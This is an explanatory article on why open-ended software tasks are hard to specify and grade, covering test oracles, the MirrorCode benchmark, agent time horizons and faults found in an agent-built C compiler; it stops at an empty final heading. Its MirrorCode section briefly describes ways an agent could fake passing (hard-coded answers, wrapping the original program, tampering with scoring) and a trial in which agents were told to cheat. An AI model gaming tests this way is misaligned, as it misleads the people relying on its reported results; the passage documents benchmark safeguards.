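# Why open-ended software tasks are hard to specify and grade

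## What does it mean to specify and grade a software task?

A software task is a request for a program. Specifying the task means writing down what the program must do, and grading it means deciding whether the finished program does it. Companies that order software do both, as do programming teachers and researchers who evaluate coding agents, which are AI models that write, run and revise code over many steps.

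### A page for booking meeting rooms

Suppose an office wants a web page where staff can book its ten meeting rooms. A group that has booked a room should find it free when it arrives for its meeting. This is a requirement, something the people who want the software need it to do, whether or not anyone has written it down. The specification is the written statement of what the software must do. For this page, it might read: "A staff member picks a room, a date, a start time and an end time. The page saves the booking unless it overlaps a saved booking for the same room. If it overlaps, the page refuses the booking and tells the user that the room is not free."

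The specification already leaves out a small part of the requirement. Everyone in the office would say that a meeting that ends at 11:00 doesn't overlap one that starts at 11:00, but nobody thought to write that down.

A test runs the software on one input and compares the result with an expected one. MIT's *Reading 2* (2025), a text for a software construction course, defines a test case as a choice of inputs and the output the specification requires, and a test suite as a set of test cases. A test case for the booking page could save a booking for Room 4 on Tuesday from 10:00 to 11:00, request the same room and time again, and check that the page refuses the second request.

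The input here must include more than what the user types. The same request should succeed on an empty calendar, so the bookings already in the database are also part of the input. SWEBOK's *Chapter 4*, the testing chapter of a guide to what software engineers should know, points out that an input value alone does not always determine a test, because a complex system may react to the same value in different ways. *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, a 2015 survey by Barr, Harman and colleagues, goes further and treats anything that can change the system's behaviour as a stimulus, including configuration settings and the contents of database tables. A tester may observe an equally broad range of things, from the words on the screen to the time the program takes.

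A test oracle is whatever decides whether the response was right. In the test above, the oracle is a stored answer, "refused". It could instead be a rule that no two saved bookings for the same room overlap after any series of requests. The old booking program that the office is replacing could also be the oracle, provided everyone agrees to take its answers as correct, as could the office manager looking at the screen. Barr and colleagues define an oracle as a partial function from a sequence of actions and observations to true or false. "Partial" means that it gives no verdict for some sequences. For example, the overlap rule doesn't determine whether the page should let somebody book a room for three weeks.

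### Why nobody can run every test

Testing a program on every input to be certain about it can take centuries, even if the program only adds two 32-bit integers (whole numbers stored in 32 binary digits). Each integer can take 2^32 values, about 4.3 billion, so there are 2^64 possible pairs, or roughly 1.8 × 10^19. A computer that checks a billion pairs a second would need about 585 years to check them all.

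In *Notes on Structured Programming*, Dijkstra (1970) made the argument about a real machine. His university in Eindhoven had a computer with circuitry for multiplying two 27-bit integers, which allows 2^54 different multiplications. At some tens of microseconds each, he estimated that trying them all would take more than 10,000 years. At a billion a second, it would take about seven months, but trying every pair of 32-bit integers would still take nearly six centuries, because each pair has ten more bits.

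Dijkstra also noted that the multiplier will carry out practically none of its possible multiplications over its working life. Its users still want every one to be right, because they don't know in advance which few they will need. Testing a sample can't show that all of them are right, so he concluded that a programmer can use testing "to show the presence of bugs, but never to show their absence". A failed test proves that there is a fault if the test's expected answer is right, but a passed test proves only that the program handled one input.

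The essay *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence* describes an exception to the rule. If a function has a finite number of possible inputs, trying all of them proves it correct. In practice the number must also be small enough to test, as it is for a function of a single 32-bit number, which has 4.3 billion inputs. The tester Doug Hoffman worked on such a case on a massively parallel computer. *The Hoffman Heuristic* quotes his lesson that one may need 4 billion computations to find 2 errors. He added that even covering all the input and result values is not enough to be certain. One reason is that the answer can depend on what happened earlier, as it does on the booking page.

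That dependence also gives the page far more possible cases than the adder. If a working day has eighteen half-hour slots, ten rooms have 180 slots, each free or taken. That makes 2^180, or about 10^54, possible calendars for a single day, without counting the different requests someone could make.

In other branches of engineering, such as hard drive manufacturing, a company can test 1% of its products and infer the defect rate of the whole lot. According to an MIT course text, this inference works poorly for software because it assumes that the things sampled are fairly uniform, and a program can work over a wide range of inputs and then fail abruptly at one point. In one of the text's exercises, a function receives a list of 32 true-or-false values and should return true only if all of them are true. Its loop stops one place too early, so it never checks the last value. The function's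 imaginary author tests it on a list that is all true and on one that alternates between false and true, and gets the right answer both times. Of the 4.3 billion possible lists, the function fails only on the one with 31 trues followed by a false.

Real products have had faults nearly as hard to find. Intel's Pentium chip made division errors because five entries were missing from a table it used to divide. In *Anatomy of the Pentium Bug*, Pratt (2005) put the error rate at one in every 40 billion random divisions at single precision. At double precision, which is more exact, the rate was one in 9 billion, or one error in 75 minutes of continuous dividing. Those rates assume random data, which the data in real calculations may not resemble. The chance that a sample of test inputs reveals a fault depends on how the sample is distributed and on which inputs trigger the fault.

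Testing always involves choosing which cases to run. SWEBOK defines testing as checking a program's behaviour on a finite set of cases, "suitably selected" from a usually infinite domain.

### Who knows the right answer?

Besides choosing inputs, testers must check whether the outputs are correct. This is easy for the adder, since anyone with a second calculator can check a sum, but Elaine Weyuker pointed out in *On Testing Non-Testable Programs* (1982) that it is often hard. She called a program non-testable if it has no oracle (a way to tell whether its output is correct), or if an oracle is possible in theory but finding the right output is too difficult in practice. Some programs are non-testable because people wrote them to find out something they did not know. If engineers already knew what stress a new bridge will bear at a given joint, they would not need a program to compute it.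 Other programs produce so much output that no one can check it all.

Barr and colleagues call this the test oracle problem, the challenge of distinguishing correct behaviour from potentially incorrect behaviour for a given input. They note that nearly four decades of research had produced many advances in generating test inputs automatically, but that none of them supplies the expected answers. A tool could send a million requests to the booking page overnight, and the office would still not know how many of the responses were right.

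The survey sorts the available remedies by where the oracle comes from:

- A formal specification can serve as an oracle, if somebody has written one.
- Testers can derive an oracle from other material, such as an earlier version of the program or its documentation.
- Some faults, such as a crash, are obvious without any knowledge of what the program is for.
- Where no automatic oracle exists, a person has to judge, and research can only try to reduce the labour.

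On the booking page, a crash detector takes almost no effort to set up but would miss every double booking. The rule against overlaps takes a programmer a few minutes to write and can then check all million responses. A person still has to judge whether the refusal message makes sense to a new employee and what should happen to a weekly meeting that falls on a public holiday, because neither check can settle those questions.

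Barr and colleagues also found 694 publications from 1978 to 2012, of which 317 dealt with oracles from specifications and only 56 with the lack of an automatic oracle. Yet they say that most testing in industry is done without formal specifications or automatic oracles of any kind, so testers may have to check every case by hand. Their counts come from keyword searches and are rough, but they suggest that research had focused more on testing with specifications than on the situation most testers were in.

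### The false pass and the false fail

A grader gives a false pass when it grades incorrect software as correct, and a false fail when it grades acceptable software as wrong.

The test that requests Room 4 twice for the same hour can produce a false pass. A program that compares only the start times of bookings would refuse the second request and pass. If that is the only test of overlaps, the program gets full marks, even though it would let one group book the room from 10:00 to 11:00 and another from 10:30 to 11:30.

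For a false fail, suppose the test looks for the exact words "Room not free" on the screen. A second program refuses the double booking and displays "Room 4 already has a booking at that time". This program does what the specification requires, but it fails because the test requires a phrase that isn't in the specification.

Barr and colleagues formalize these errors by comparing an actual oracle D with a perfect oracle G, the ground truth, which always gives the right answer. D is sound if D(a) implies G(a) for every run a of the program, so that D gives no false passes. D is complete if G(a) implies D(a) for every run, so that it gives no false fails. They write that, in general, an oracle cannot be both. G serves only to define these terms, since nobody has access to it outside trivial cases.

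These definitions apply to one run at a time, but a grade applies to the whole program. In the double-booking example, the stored answer "refused" was correct for the run that the test performed. The faulty program passed because no test requested 10:30, and a better oracle would not have changed that. A test suite can therefore produce a false pass even when every check in it is sound.

MIT's course text sets two requirements for a test suite, one for each of the two errors. The suite should be correct, meaning that it accepts every program the specification allows, and thorough, meaning that it finds the mistakes programmers are likely to make. It is easy to meet one requirement without the other. An empty suite is correct but not thorough, because it accepts every program, including the broken ones. A suite that requires a character-for-character match with one particular program's output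 will catch many faults, but it will also reject most of the acceptable alternatives.

### Open-ended tasks

Sorting a list of numbers is about as far from open-ended as a task can get. The whole of its correctness takes two lines:

1. No number in the output is larger than the one after it.
2. The output contains the same numbers as the input, each the same number of times.

Both lines are necessary. With only the first, a program that always returns an empty list would pass, since an empty list contains nothing out of order. With both, a short program can check the output for any list, even if nobody has worked out the sorted order beforehand. There are still too many possible inputs to test them all, so Dijkstra's point applies to sorting too. But each output is easy to check, and competent judges will agree on whether it is correct.

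An open-ended task is one that many different programs could satisfy and whose specification does not settle every behaviour that matters. Sorting a list of numbers can also be done in many ways, but every correct program must produce the same output. Two good room-booking pages may differ in nearly everything a user sees. One might show the day as a grid and simply reject a clashing request, while the other shows a list and also suggests the next free room. A test that compares each page with a stored answer based on the first may well fail the second.

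Gaps in the specification are a separate problem. The one above doesn't cover whether a manager may move somebody else's booking, or what happens to the bookings of a person who leaves the company, and the office will care about both. There may be no correct answer for an oracle to use until somebody in the office decides. Barr and colleagues allow for this possibility when they remark that one could treat human judges as correct by definition. Correctness then becomes a matter of subjective assessment, and the approach fails when two judges disagree.

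Meir Lehman, who studied how large programs change over the years, made a similar distinction in 1980. *Lehman's SPE-classfication* (Expressions of Change, 2017) summarises his three types. S-type programs have a function that a specification formally defines. P-type programs, the middle category, solve problems that can be stated precisely, but their solutions have to approximate reality. E-type programs mechanise some human or social activity and are part of the real world. The booking page is E-type, and installing such a program also changes the activity it serves. Once staff can see the calendar filling up, some of them will start to book rooms they may not need, and the office will want a limit that it had no reason to ask for before.

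*Laws of Program Evolution*, a set of teaching slides from the University of Washington, uses sorting as its example of a well-defined program, where the challenge is making it efficient. Sorting stays well-defined only when the items are plain numbers. If the task is to list staff by surname, the two lines above no longer determine which of two people named Smith comes first. They also don't determine whether "de Vries" belongs under D or V, and readers in Belgium and the Netherlands expect different answers.

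## Is a longer task always harder to grade?

How long a program takes to write doesn't determine how hard it is to grade. A programmer could write that list of staff by surname in ten minutes, and the office could spend longer than that arguing about where "de Vries" belongs. An exact copy of the office's old booking program in a newer programming language might take months to write, but a grader only has to run both programs on the same requests and compare what they print.

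The two do tend to go together. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, point out that difficult, realistic tasks often have success criteria so complex that a person has to do the grading. Still, there are tasks for each of the four combinations:

| | Easy to judge | Hard to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Quick to write | A script that converts data files to another format, with examples to follow (about an hour) | A rule for what the booking page does when a weekly meeting falls on a public holiday (about an hour) |
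| Slow to write | A new version of a 16,000-line program whose output must match the original's (2 to 17 weeks) | A booking system that a company's offices in five countries will all want to use (months) |

The script is a task used by Kwa and colleagues, who give its length as 56 minutes. The 16,000-line program is also real, and the estimate of 2 to 17 weeks comes from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks progress in AI. The times in the right-hand column are guesses for illustration.

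### Rebuilding a program without its source code

The 16,000-line program comes from MirrorCode, a benchmark (a fixed set of tasks for comparing AI models) that Epoch AI developed with METR, an organisation that tests what AI models can do. In each task, a coding agent must rewrite one of 25 existing programs from scratch. The programs include Unix utilities, interpreters (programs that run code written in another language) and tools for cryptography, compression and bioinformatics. All have a command-line interface, meaning a user types a command and the program prints text in reply.

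As Epoch AI describes it, a task proceeds as follows:

1. The agent receives the original program in a form that it can run but not read. It can try any command and see the output. It also receives the documentation and some example tests.
2. The agent has no source code and no internet connection, so it can't look the program up or install other people's code. It has to devise a structure for the whole program, where a translator could go through the old code piece by piece.
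3. While it works, the agent can score its code against the example tests without ending the session.
4. When the agent submits its code, the scoring system copies the code to a separate environment that doesn't contain the original program. It then runs hundreds to thousands of tests. On average, 34% of a program's tests are hidden ones, which the agent has never seen.
5. The output must match the original's exactly, including any error messages. The agent solves the task only if it passes every test.

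The developers took some tests from the original programs' test suites and from real-world data, and generated others with the help of a language model. The original program supplies the expected output for every input. A reference program like this, an existing program whose behaviour counts as the right answer, removes the test oracle problem that Barr and colleagues described.

Several of the rules exist to prevent false passes. An agent could store the answers to the example tests in a table and print them on request, but its program would fail the hidden tests. It could submit a thin wrapper that passes every command to the original program, but the original is missing from the scoring environment. The agent also can't tamper with the scoring, which takes place outside its working environment. In a trial, Epoch AI told agents to get a high score by cheating, and none succeeded with the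 current set-up.

Exact matching would normally cause false fails, like the test that demanded the words "Room not free". In MirrorCode, the agent knows that it must reproduce the original program's wording, and it can find that wording by running the original. It can answer nearly any other question about what the program should do in the same way, because the original's developers already made those decisions. MirrorCode's tasks are therefore very large without being very open-ended, since the agent has to make thousands of decisions about how to build the program but almost none about what it should do.

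A perfect score still doesn't prove that the two programs agree on every possible command, for the reason Dijkstra gave about his multiplier. The tests also don't measure how well the code is written, so a program that nobody could maintain can pass.

### What models have achieved on MirrorCode

The main example in Epoch AI's *MirrorCode* is gotree, a bioinformatics toolkit with more than 40 commands and about 16,000 lines of Go code. Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt it in 14 hours for $251, although even the best versions failed one of the 2,001 tests. Epoch AI thinks an engineer would need 2 to 17 weeks without AI. At 40 hours a week, that is 80 to 680 hours, or roughly 6 to 49 times as long as the model took.

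When Epoch AI announced the benchmark on 26 June, Opus 4.7 had the highest score, solving 56% of the tasks (*The Epoch Brief*, 2026). GPT-5.5 scored 44% and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scored 32%, according to The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days*. All the models could reliably rebuild the small programs, but none could rebuild any of the largest, although a failed attempt typically still passed at least 90% of the tests. One run on one of the largest programs lasted 19 days and cost $2,600.

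The larger programs were clearly harder to write, but their size made little difference to the grading, because a computer compares two pieces of text the same way whether the program being tested took an hour or 19 days to write.

Epoch AI's regularly updated leaderboard leaves out the small programs and tests each model on 15 medium and large ones. The agent writes each program in two languages, usually Go and the much rarer Ada, which makes 30 tasks. A model gets three attempts at each task, with up to seven days and 10 billion tokens (the units of text that a model reads and writes) per attempt. These scores aren't comparable with the launch results, which covered all 25 programs and had no time limit. Epoch AI describes MirrorCode as "not fully solved".

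Most of the originals are open-source programs, so the models have probably seen their code during training. An agent that remembered gotree's code would have a much easier job than one that had to work it out. Epoch AI screened the models for signs that they had memorised particular programs. The models rebuilt several programs they showed no signs of having memorised, and failed on some they did show signs of having memorised. Epoch AI concludes that memorisation may have contributed to the results but did not dominate them. This makes the scores a less certain guide to how the models would do on unfamiliar software, but it doesn't affect the grades, which measure whether a program gives the right output, however the agent came up with the code.

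### Why cheap checking also helps the agent

The property that makes these tasks easy to grade may also make them easier for agents to do. Ryan Greenblatt makes this argument in Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026), where "SWE" stands for software engineering. He describes a loop in which the agent writes a test suite, runs its program against it, fixes what fails and repeats for as long as the budget lasts. Agents often make poor decisions without noticing, but inside the loop such a mistake usually shows up as a failed test, and the agent can fix it.

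The loop requires that small fixes add up to a better program, that a good enough test suite is fairly easy to write, and that running the suite takes few resources. Greenblatt thinks many well-specified command-line programs meet all three conditions. He expects the loop to work less well for software with many processes running at once or difficult algorithms, because such software is harder to build bit by bit.

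In his account, easy checking helps at two stages. Before anyone uses the model, its developer can train it on tasks of this kind, because training by trial and error needs an automatic score for every attempt. The developer can also use those scores to compare versions of the model. Later, when the model is working on a particular program, it can check its own progress and keep going.

If a developer has hidden tests but the agent has no easy way to check its answer, the developer can still train on the task, but the agent has to guess whether it has finished. Greenblatt's impression is that agents do far better when they can check their own work, and that this matters more than whether the developer can score it. Two tasks in the 2025 paper by Kwa and colleagues are consistent with this. Both asked the agent to work out a hidden mathematical function that it could not probe freely. They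 were among the hardest tasks of their length for the models, even though all the tasks in the paper were scored automatically.

Greenblatt also put a number on the advantage, using a measure that Kwa and colleagues introduced. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task that it completes half the time, where length means how long the task takes a skilled person. Kwa and colleagues estimate it by fitting this curve to the model's results:

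p = σ(β × (log h − log t))

Here p is the chance that the model succeeds at a task, t is the time a person needs for it, and h is the model's time horizon. The number β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. When t equals h, the part in brackets is zero and p is one half. OpenAI's o3 had a horizon of around 110 minutes on METR's tasks in 2025.

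Greenblatt estimates that horizons are around 20 times longer on tasks that take little effort to check and need few new ideas than on METR's task suite. For a model with a horizon of 10 hours on METR's tasks, this would mean 200 hours, or five working weeks. He had previously expected a factor of about 4, and he considers a factor well above 100 plausible.

This is a personal estimate, and nobody has measured it on a fixed set of tasks. Greenblatt drew on his own trials, a C compiler that Claude wrote almost entirely by itself, and some unpublished results from others. In his two largest trials, he gave agents software projects that he thought would take a person 3 to 30 years. He spent an hour or two writing guidance, and the agents then completed what looked to him like 3 to 12 months of useful work, with bugs and missing features. He chose not to say what the projects were, so other people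 can't check that judgement. The factor of 20 also applies only to a 50% success rate, and he thinks the horizon for 90% success is much shorter.

Another of his trials suggests that easy checking isn't enough. He asked agents to improve AI research work that was already close to its best. They made only as much progress as a strong professional would make in somewhere between a few days and a little over a week, because they were bad at finding promising ideas and deciding which to pursue. They could measure every attempt, but most were minor adjustments.

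### Work for a very large team of newcomers

One reply to Greenblatt's post offered a different explanation for the long horizons. The writer imagined an unlimited supply of people working on a project, each leaving after a fixed number of hours, and asked how many hours each person would need for the project to succeed. For rebuilding a program, the answer might be a few days. A newcomer could pick one failing test, run the original program to see what should happen, write the missing part and rerun the tests to check that nothing else had broken. A project that would take one engineer a year might then be split into pieces that each take a week or less.

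On this view, agents do well at such projects largely because the work is easy to split up and delegate, and less because they were trained on checkable tasks. If training is the main cause, developers could extend the success to any task they can score automatically. But if the main cause is that the work splits easily, agents will continue to struggle with work that is hard to hand over to a stranger, even when it has a perfect test suite.

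Greenblatt broadly agreed, and thought it reasonably likely that the horizon would be only a few days by this measure. He added that his own figure assumed the agent's budget was a moderate fraction of what a person would cost, from 1% to 100% depending on the task, rather than enough for unlimited labour.

A reader commenting on Epoch AI's launch announcement makes a similar objection to MirrorCode itself, arguing that the 25 programs are essentially collections of standard, separate functions, each straightforward to write. That fits the success with small programs, but it fits less well with the failure of every model on the largest ones. If those were only longer lists of easy pieces, a 19-day run should have been enough to finish them. Size seems to add some difficulty of its own, even where an agent can check each piece.

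### Short tasks that are hard to judge

People informally call a task fuzzy if it is hard to evaluate. Some tasks are fuzzier than others. A task can be fuzzy because nobody has made the goal clear, or because the goal is clear but it's hard to find out whether the software meets it.

The goal of the rule about public holidays is unclear. When a weekly meeting falls on a holiday, the booking page could cancel it, leave it in place or move it to the next working day. A programmer could write any of these in about an hour and test it in a few minutes, but the grader would still not know which one the office wants. The office may not know either until a team loses its room on a holiday when its colleagues abroad are working.

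Redwood Research gives speeding up the training of a large AI model as an example of a clear goal that is hard to check. The engineers want the training to go faster without making the model worse. A programmer may only have to change a few lines, but the company needs an expensive experiment to see what the change does at full scale. Spending more time and money would settle this question, unlike the one about holidays, which no amount of computing would settle.

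Fuzzy tasks rarely appear in benchmarks, because a benchmark needs a grade for every attempt. Leaving them out biases the results if much of real software work is fuzzy, and long projects are plausibly fuzzier than short ones. Suppose a company has 100 month-long projects, and a computer could grade 30 of them. An agent would succeed at 24 of those 30 and at 14 of the 70 fuzzy ones. The agent would score 80% on a benchmark made from the gradable projects, but its true success rate at this company would be 38%.

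The bias probably makes agents look better than they are, because agents can often check their own work on tasks that a computer can grade. Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that their own suite has this problem. All of their tasks have automatic scores, and they write that realistic tasks rarely do.

Paying people to grade fuzzy tasks soon becomes expensive. One guideline is to spend no more on grading a task, over its whole life, than it cost to have a person do the task once. If grading an attempt takes 5% as long as doing the task, the budget covers about 20 grades. For a month-long task of 160 hours, each grade would take a full working day. A benchmark that gives every model three attempts, as MirrorCode's leaderboard does, could grade only six models within the budget.

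Using work that engineers are already doing can reduce the effort of grading. Before starting a job, an engineer saves a copy of the code and a rough statement of the aim. The engineer then does the job, and an agent later attempts it from the saved copy. Because the engineer has just done the work, they can judge the agent's version much faster than an outsider could. But this would be little help with something like a strategy document, where two experts may disagree about whether it is good.

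### Measuring how messy a task is

Kwa and colleagues tried to measure how much conditions like these affect AI models. They listed 16 factors that make real work "messier" than the typical benchmark task. Two contractors and a researcher marked which factors were present in each of the suite's longer tasks, giving each one a score from 0 to 16.

Some of the factors concern the difficulty of knowing whether the work is right:

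- The task provides no way for the agent to check its answer as it goes along.
- The agent doesn't know all the criteria for its score, and this makes it unsure what to do.
- A solution could satisfy every stated condition and still be useless, and the scoring takes this into account. For example, an agent might train a small language model that meets the stated accuracy target but needs a minute to produce each token.

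Messiness in this sense is broader than fuzziness, because most of the other factors make a task harder to do without making it harder to grade. They include mistakes that the agent can't undo, limited resources, an environment that changes while it works, and opponents that exploit its errors.

The average task had a messiness score of 3.2, and none scored above 8. Kwa and colleagues think that "write a good research paper" would score between 9 and 15. Few tasks in their suite fell in the messier half of the scale, as one would expect if hard-to-grade tasks rarely get into benchmarks.

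The models did worse on messy tasks than task length alone would predict. Each additional point of messiness lowered the average success rate by roughly 8.1%. Messiness explained about a quarter of the variation in the gap between the models' actual success and the success predicted from length (R² = 0.251).

These figures describe models from 2023 to 2025, from GPT-4 to o3, and may not hold for later ones. Kwa and colleagues warn that they may have exaggerated the effect, because they chose factors they expected to trouble the models of the time. The models improved at a similar rate on messier and cleaner tasks. On tasks of less than an hour, success rates rose by 40 percentage points between January 2023 and May 2025 in both the messier half and the cleaner half.

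Messier tasks also tended to be longer, and very few short tasks had a high messiness score. The analysis therefore provides little evidence about quick tasks that are hard to judge, like the holiday rule.

A small experiment in the same paper showed how hard it is to predict the effect of a particular kind of messiness. The original task was to find a fact in a folder of documents, and the question mentioned "the AR report". Kwa and colleagues made a messier version by giving the files meaningless names and removing the mention of the report. People took 53 minutes on average for the messy version and 24 minutes for the original. OpenAI's model o1 did better on the messy version, succeeding 50% of the time compared with 34%. On the original task, it had often searched for the exact words "AR report", found nothing because the document was called "ARA report", and then guessed.

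## Why does software that works on ordinary inputs fail on edge cases?

Conventional programs can also respond very differently to two inputs that look almost the same. A program checks conditions, such as whether the requested room is free, and runs different code depending on the results. These conditions divide the possible inputs into groups, and the program handles all the inputs in a group the same way. Most ordinary inputs fall into a few large groups, which a handful of tests will usually cover. An edge case, a permitted but unusual input that needs its own handling, tends to fall into a small group. Tests won't reveal a fault in how the program handles that group unless they include an input from it.

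### Small regions on the booking page

To prevent overlaps, the booking page should refuse a request that starts before a saved booking ends and ends after that booking starts. If the programmer mistakenly writes "at or before" and "at or after", the page will refuse a meeting that starts at 11:00 because another one ends at 11:00.

A day of eighteen half-hour slots allows 171 possible bookings, which makes 29,241 possible pairs of a saved booking and a request. The faulty page correctly handles the 66.9% of pairs that overlap and the 26.5% that have a gap between them. It fails only on the other 6.6%, where one booking ends exactly when the other starts. If the page accepts times to the minute, that share falls to about 0.25%.

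A tester who tried a few random pairs of meetings could easily miss the fault, but the staff would probably find it on the first morning, because people often book meetings back to back. The share of possible inputs that trigger a fault is a poor guide to how often users will trigger it.

In this example, the programmer put the border between two regions in the wrong place. Programmers also leave borders out altogether:

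- **Empty inputs.** A monthly report divides the hours booked in each room by the number of bookings, to give the average length of a meeting. It works for every room except one that nobody booked, where it divides by zero.
- **Number ranges.** The page numbers its bookings and stores each number in 16 bits, in a format that goes up to 32,767. At 80 bookings a day, the page works for about 410 working days and then fails.
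- **Clock changes.** In Germany, clocks go back from 3:00 to 2:00 on one night each autumn. A booking from 1:00 to 4:00 that night lasts four hours, but a page that subtracts the start time from the end time will count three.

Every line of code in the monthly report is reasonable, but a necessary check is missing. A test suite could run every line and still not detect the omission.

### A C compiler written by 16 agents

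A compiler translates a programmer's code into instructions a processor can run. Its inputs are whole programs, so they fall into far more regions than a booking page's inputs do. In February 2026, Anthropic released a compiler for the C programming language that 16 Claude agents had written. Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes how he ran the project.

The agents used Claude Opus 4.6 and worked in parallel for two weeks, over nearly 2,000 sessions, without internet access. They produced about 100,000 lines of Rust code at a cost of just under $20,000.

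Carlini spent most of his effort on the tests and the rest of the agents' working environment. He writes that an agent will solve whatever problem the tests define, so the tests must be nearly perfect or it will solve the wrong one. At first, each agent picked a different failing test to work on. Once the compiler passed 99% of the suite, each agent moved on to getting a different open-source program to compile.

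That arrangement broke down on the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, because all 16 agents hit the same bug and overwrote each other's fixes. Carlini then added GCC, a widely used open-source compiler, as a reference. His test system compiled most of the kernel's files with GCC and a random selection with Claude's compiler. If the resulting kernel didn't work, the bug was in the files compiled with Claude's compiler, and the agent could narrow it down by recompiling some of those files with GCC. Some bugs appeared only when Claude's compiler compiled both files in a particular pair.

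By the end, the compiler passed 99% of the tests in most compiler test suites, including GCC's "torture" suite. It could build a working Linux 6.9 for three processor families. It also compiled the databases SQLite, PostgreSQL and Redis, the video software FFmpeg, the machine emulator QEMU and the game Doom.

Carlini also lists what the compiler could not do:

- It relies on GCC for the 16-bit code that starts Linux on x86 processors. Its own version came to more than 60 kilobytes, and Linux allows 32.
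- Its assembler and linker, the tools that turn a compiler's output into a finished program, were still somewhat buggy, so he used GCC's for the demonstration.
- It fails to build some projects and can't yet replace an ordinary compiler.
- The programs it produces run slowly, even compared with what GCC produces with all its optimisations turned off.

New features and bug fixes had begun to break parts of the compiler that used to work, and Carlini thought the compiler was close to the limit of what Opus 4.6 could do.

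### What hand-written checks found

Outsiders soon tried Claude's compiler on programs they chose themselves. The blog post *CCC vs GCC* (2026) describes running 42 database operations on a copy of SQLite built with the compiler. All the results were correct, as were those of five extra tests on edge cases such as missing values, Unicode text and integer overflow. The 42 operations took 2 hours and 6 minutes, compared with about 10 seconds on a copy built by GCC without optimisation.

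For *Evaluating Claude's C Compiler Against GCC* (2026), another developer wrote small programs to test ten areas of C, and the compiler gave the right results in all ten. The tests included some well-known edge cases in arithmetic, such as negative zero and the special value "not a number", which must not equal itself. A veteran compiler writer also tested the compiler on examples of rarely used features from his own book on the C standard. According to Shape of Code's *Investigating an LLM generated C compiler*, the compiler supported complex numbers and handled odd rules about the scope of names.

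Claude's compiler did badly on programs that contain mistakes, which a compiler should reject or at least warn about. The developer who tested ten areas also tried six broken programs. GCC flagged all six, but Claude's compiler flagged only two. It accepted an instruction to store the word "hello" in a whole-number variable and a call that passed three values to a function that takes two. Shape of Code found the same weakness and suggests that it comes from the model's training data, which consists largely of code that compiles. The large programs that the agents used as tests could not have exposed this weakness, because Linux and SQLite don't contain such mistakes.

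These checks make the compiler look reliable on valid programs. They cover edge cases that experts know by name and that probably also appear in an AI model's training data.

### Programs that nobody would write

According to an early GitHub report recounted in Regehr (2026), however, the compiler mistranslated 14 of 101 programs generated by a tool called Csmith and 5 of 101 generated by another called YARPGen. These failures were miscompilations, in which a compiler gives no warning but produces a program that does something the language standard doesn't allow. At the Csmith rate, testing 31 random programs would give a 99% chance of seeing at least one miscompilation.

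John Regehr is a computer scientist whose research group developed both tools. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011), in *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, explain how Csmith works:

1. Csmith builds a C program piece by piece, choosing each piece at random from the rules of C's grammar. Some pieces are more likely than others, and the developers adjusted 80 probabilities by hand until the programs had a sensible mix of features.
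2. It checks that each new piece leaves the program with exactly one correct meaning, and discards the piece if it doesn't. The C standard of the time listed 191 kinds of operation with no defined result, such as adding two signed numbers whose sum is too large to store. Two correct compilers could handle such an operation differently, so a disagreement would prove nothing.
3. The finished program prints a checksum, a single number calculated from the final values of its variables.
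4. A script compiles the program with several compilers, runs each version and compares the checksums. If one compiler disagrees with the majority, it is probably wrong.

The fourth step, called differential testing, avoids the test oracle problem because nobody needs to know the right checksum in advance. MirrorCode uses one original program as its oracle, but differential testing compares the compilers' results with one another, and any of the compilers may be the faulty one. The method would fail if most of the compilers made the same mistake, but Yang and colleagues had never seen even two unrelated compilers produce the same wrong result for a Csmith program.

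YARPGen tracks the value of every variable as it writes a program, which helps it avoid undefined results (Livinskii, Babokin and Regehr, 2020, *Random Testing for C and C++ Compilers with YARPGen*). If an addition would overflow, for example, YARPGen turns it into a subtraction. The tool could also predict the program's final checksum, but its developers prefer to compare the outputs of different compilers because this makes it easier to shrink a failing program to a few lines.

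YARPGen also targets the borders between regions. It picks small numbers, and numbers close to the largest a type can hold, more often than uniform random selection would. Many compiler optimizations apply only to such numbers. If it selected uniformly from all 64-bit values, it would pick a number below 100 about once in 1.8 × 10^17 attempts.

### One miscompilation, line by line

Many of the faults that YARPGen found in Claude's compiler involve the difference between signed and unsigned numbers. An unsigned byte can hold 0 to 255, and a signed byte can hold −128 to 127. Both store 0 to 127 the same way, but the bits that mean 255 in an unsigned byte mean −1 in a signed one. A compiler that confuses the two will still give the right answer as long as the numbers are small.

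Yang and colleagues found a simple example of a compiler bug in the version of GCC that came with Ubuntu Linux 8.04.1. A function checked whether a signed 1 was larger than an unsigned 255. It should have returned 0, for "no", but the compiled function returned 1, as it would if the 255 had become −1. Ubuntu's changes to GCC had apparently introduced the bug, since the standard version did not have it.

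For 32-bit numbers, the two formats agree up to 2,147,483,647. Regehr gives a short program that Claude's compiler got wrong. After declaring the function that prints, it continues:

1. `unsigned long long seed;` creates a 64-bit unsigned number, which starts at zero.
2. `unsigned a = 3357492005;` creates a 32-bit unsigned number above the point where the formats diverge. In a signed variable, the same bits would mean −937,475,291.
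3. `int b;` creates a 32-bit signed number.
4. `void hash(long long *seed, int v) { *seed ^= v; }` defines a function that widens `v` to 64 bits and combines it with `seed`, bit by bit. Since `seed` is zero, the result is simply `v`.
5. `b = a / (long)3;` in the main function divides `a` by 3. The word `long` makes the 3 a 64-bit number, so the compiler must widen `a` to 64 bits too. Because `a` is unsigned, the compiler must fill the new bits with zeros, which leaves its value unchanged. The answer, rounded down, is 1,119,164,001.
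6. `hash(&seed, b);` sets `seed` to that answer.
7. `printf("%llu\n", seed);` prints 1,119,164,001.

Suppose a compiler treats `a` as signed in the fifth step. It fills the new bits with ones, so `a` becomes −937,475,291 and `b` becomes −312,491,763. The last line prints `seed` as an unsigned 64-bit number, so the output is 18,446,744,073,397,059,853. If `a` were 3,000, the same faulty compiler would correctly print 1,000.

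Regehr doesn't report the wrong number that Claude's compiler produced for this program, or which repair corrected it, but one fault he found is a plausible cause. The compiler used a fast method for dividing by a fixed number. This method is valid only for values in the signed 32-bit range, but the compiler also used it for many unsigned values outside that range.

### Eleven repairs, and a count of 34

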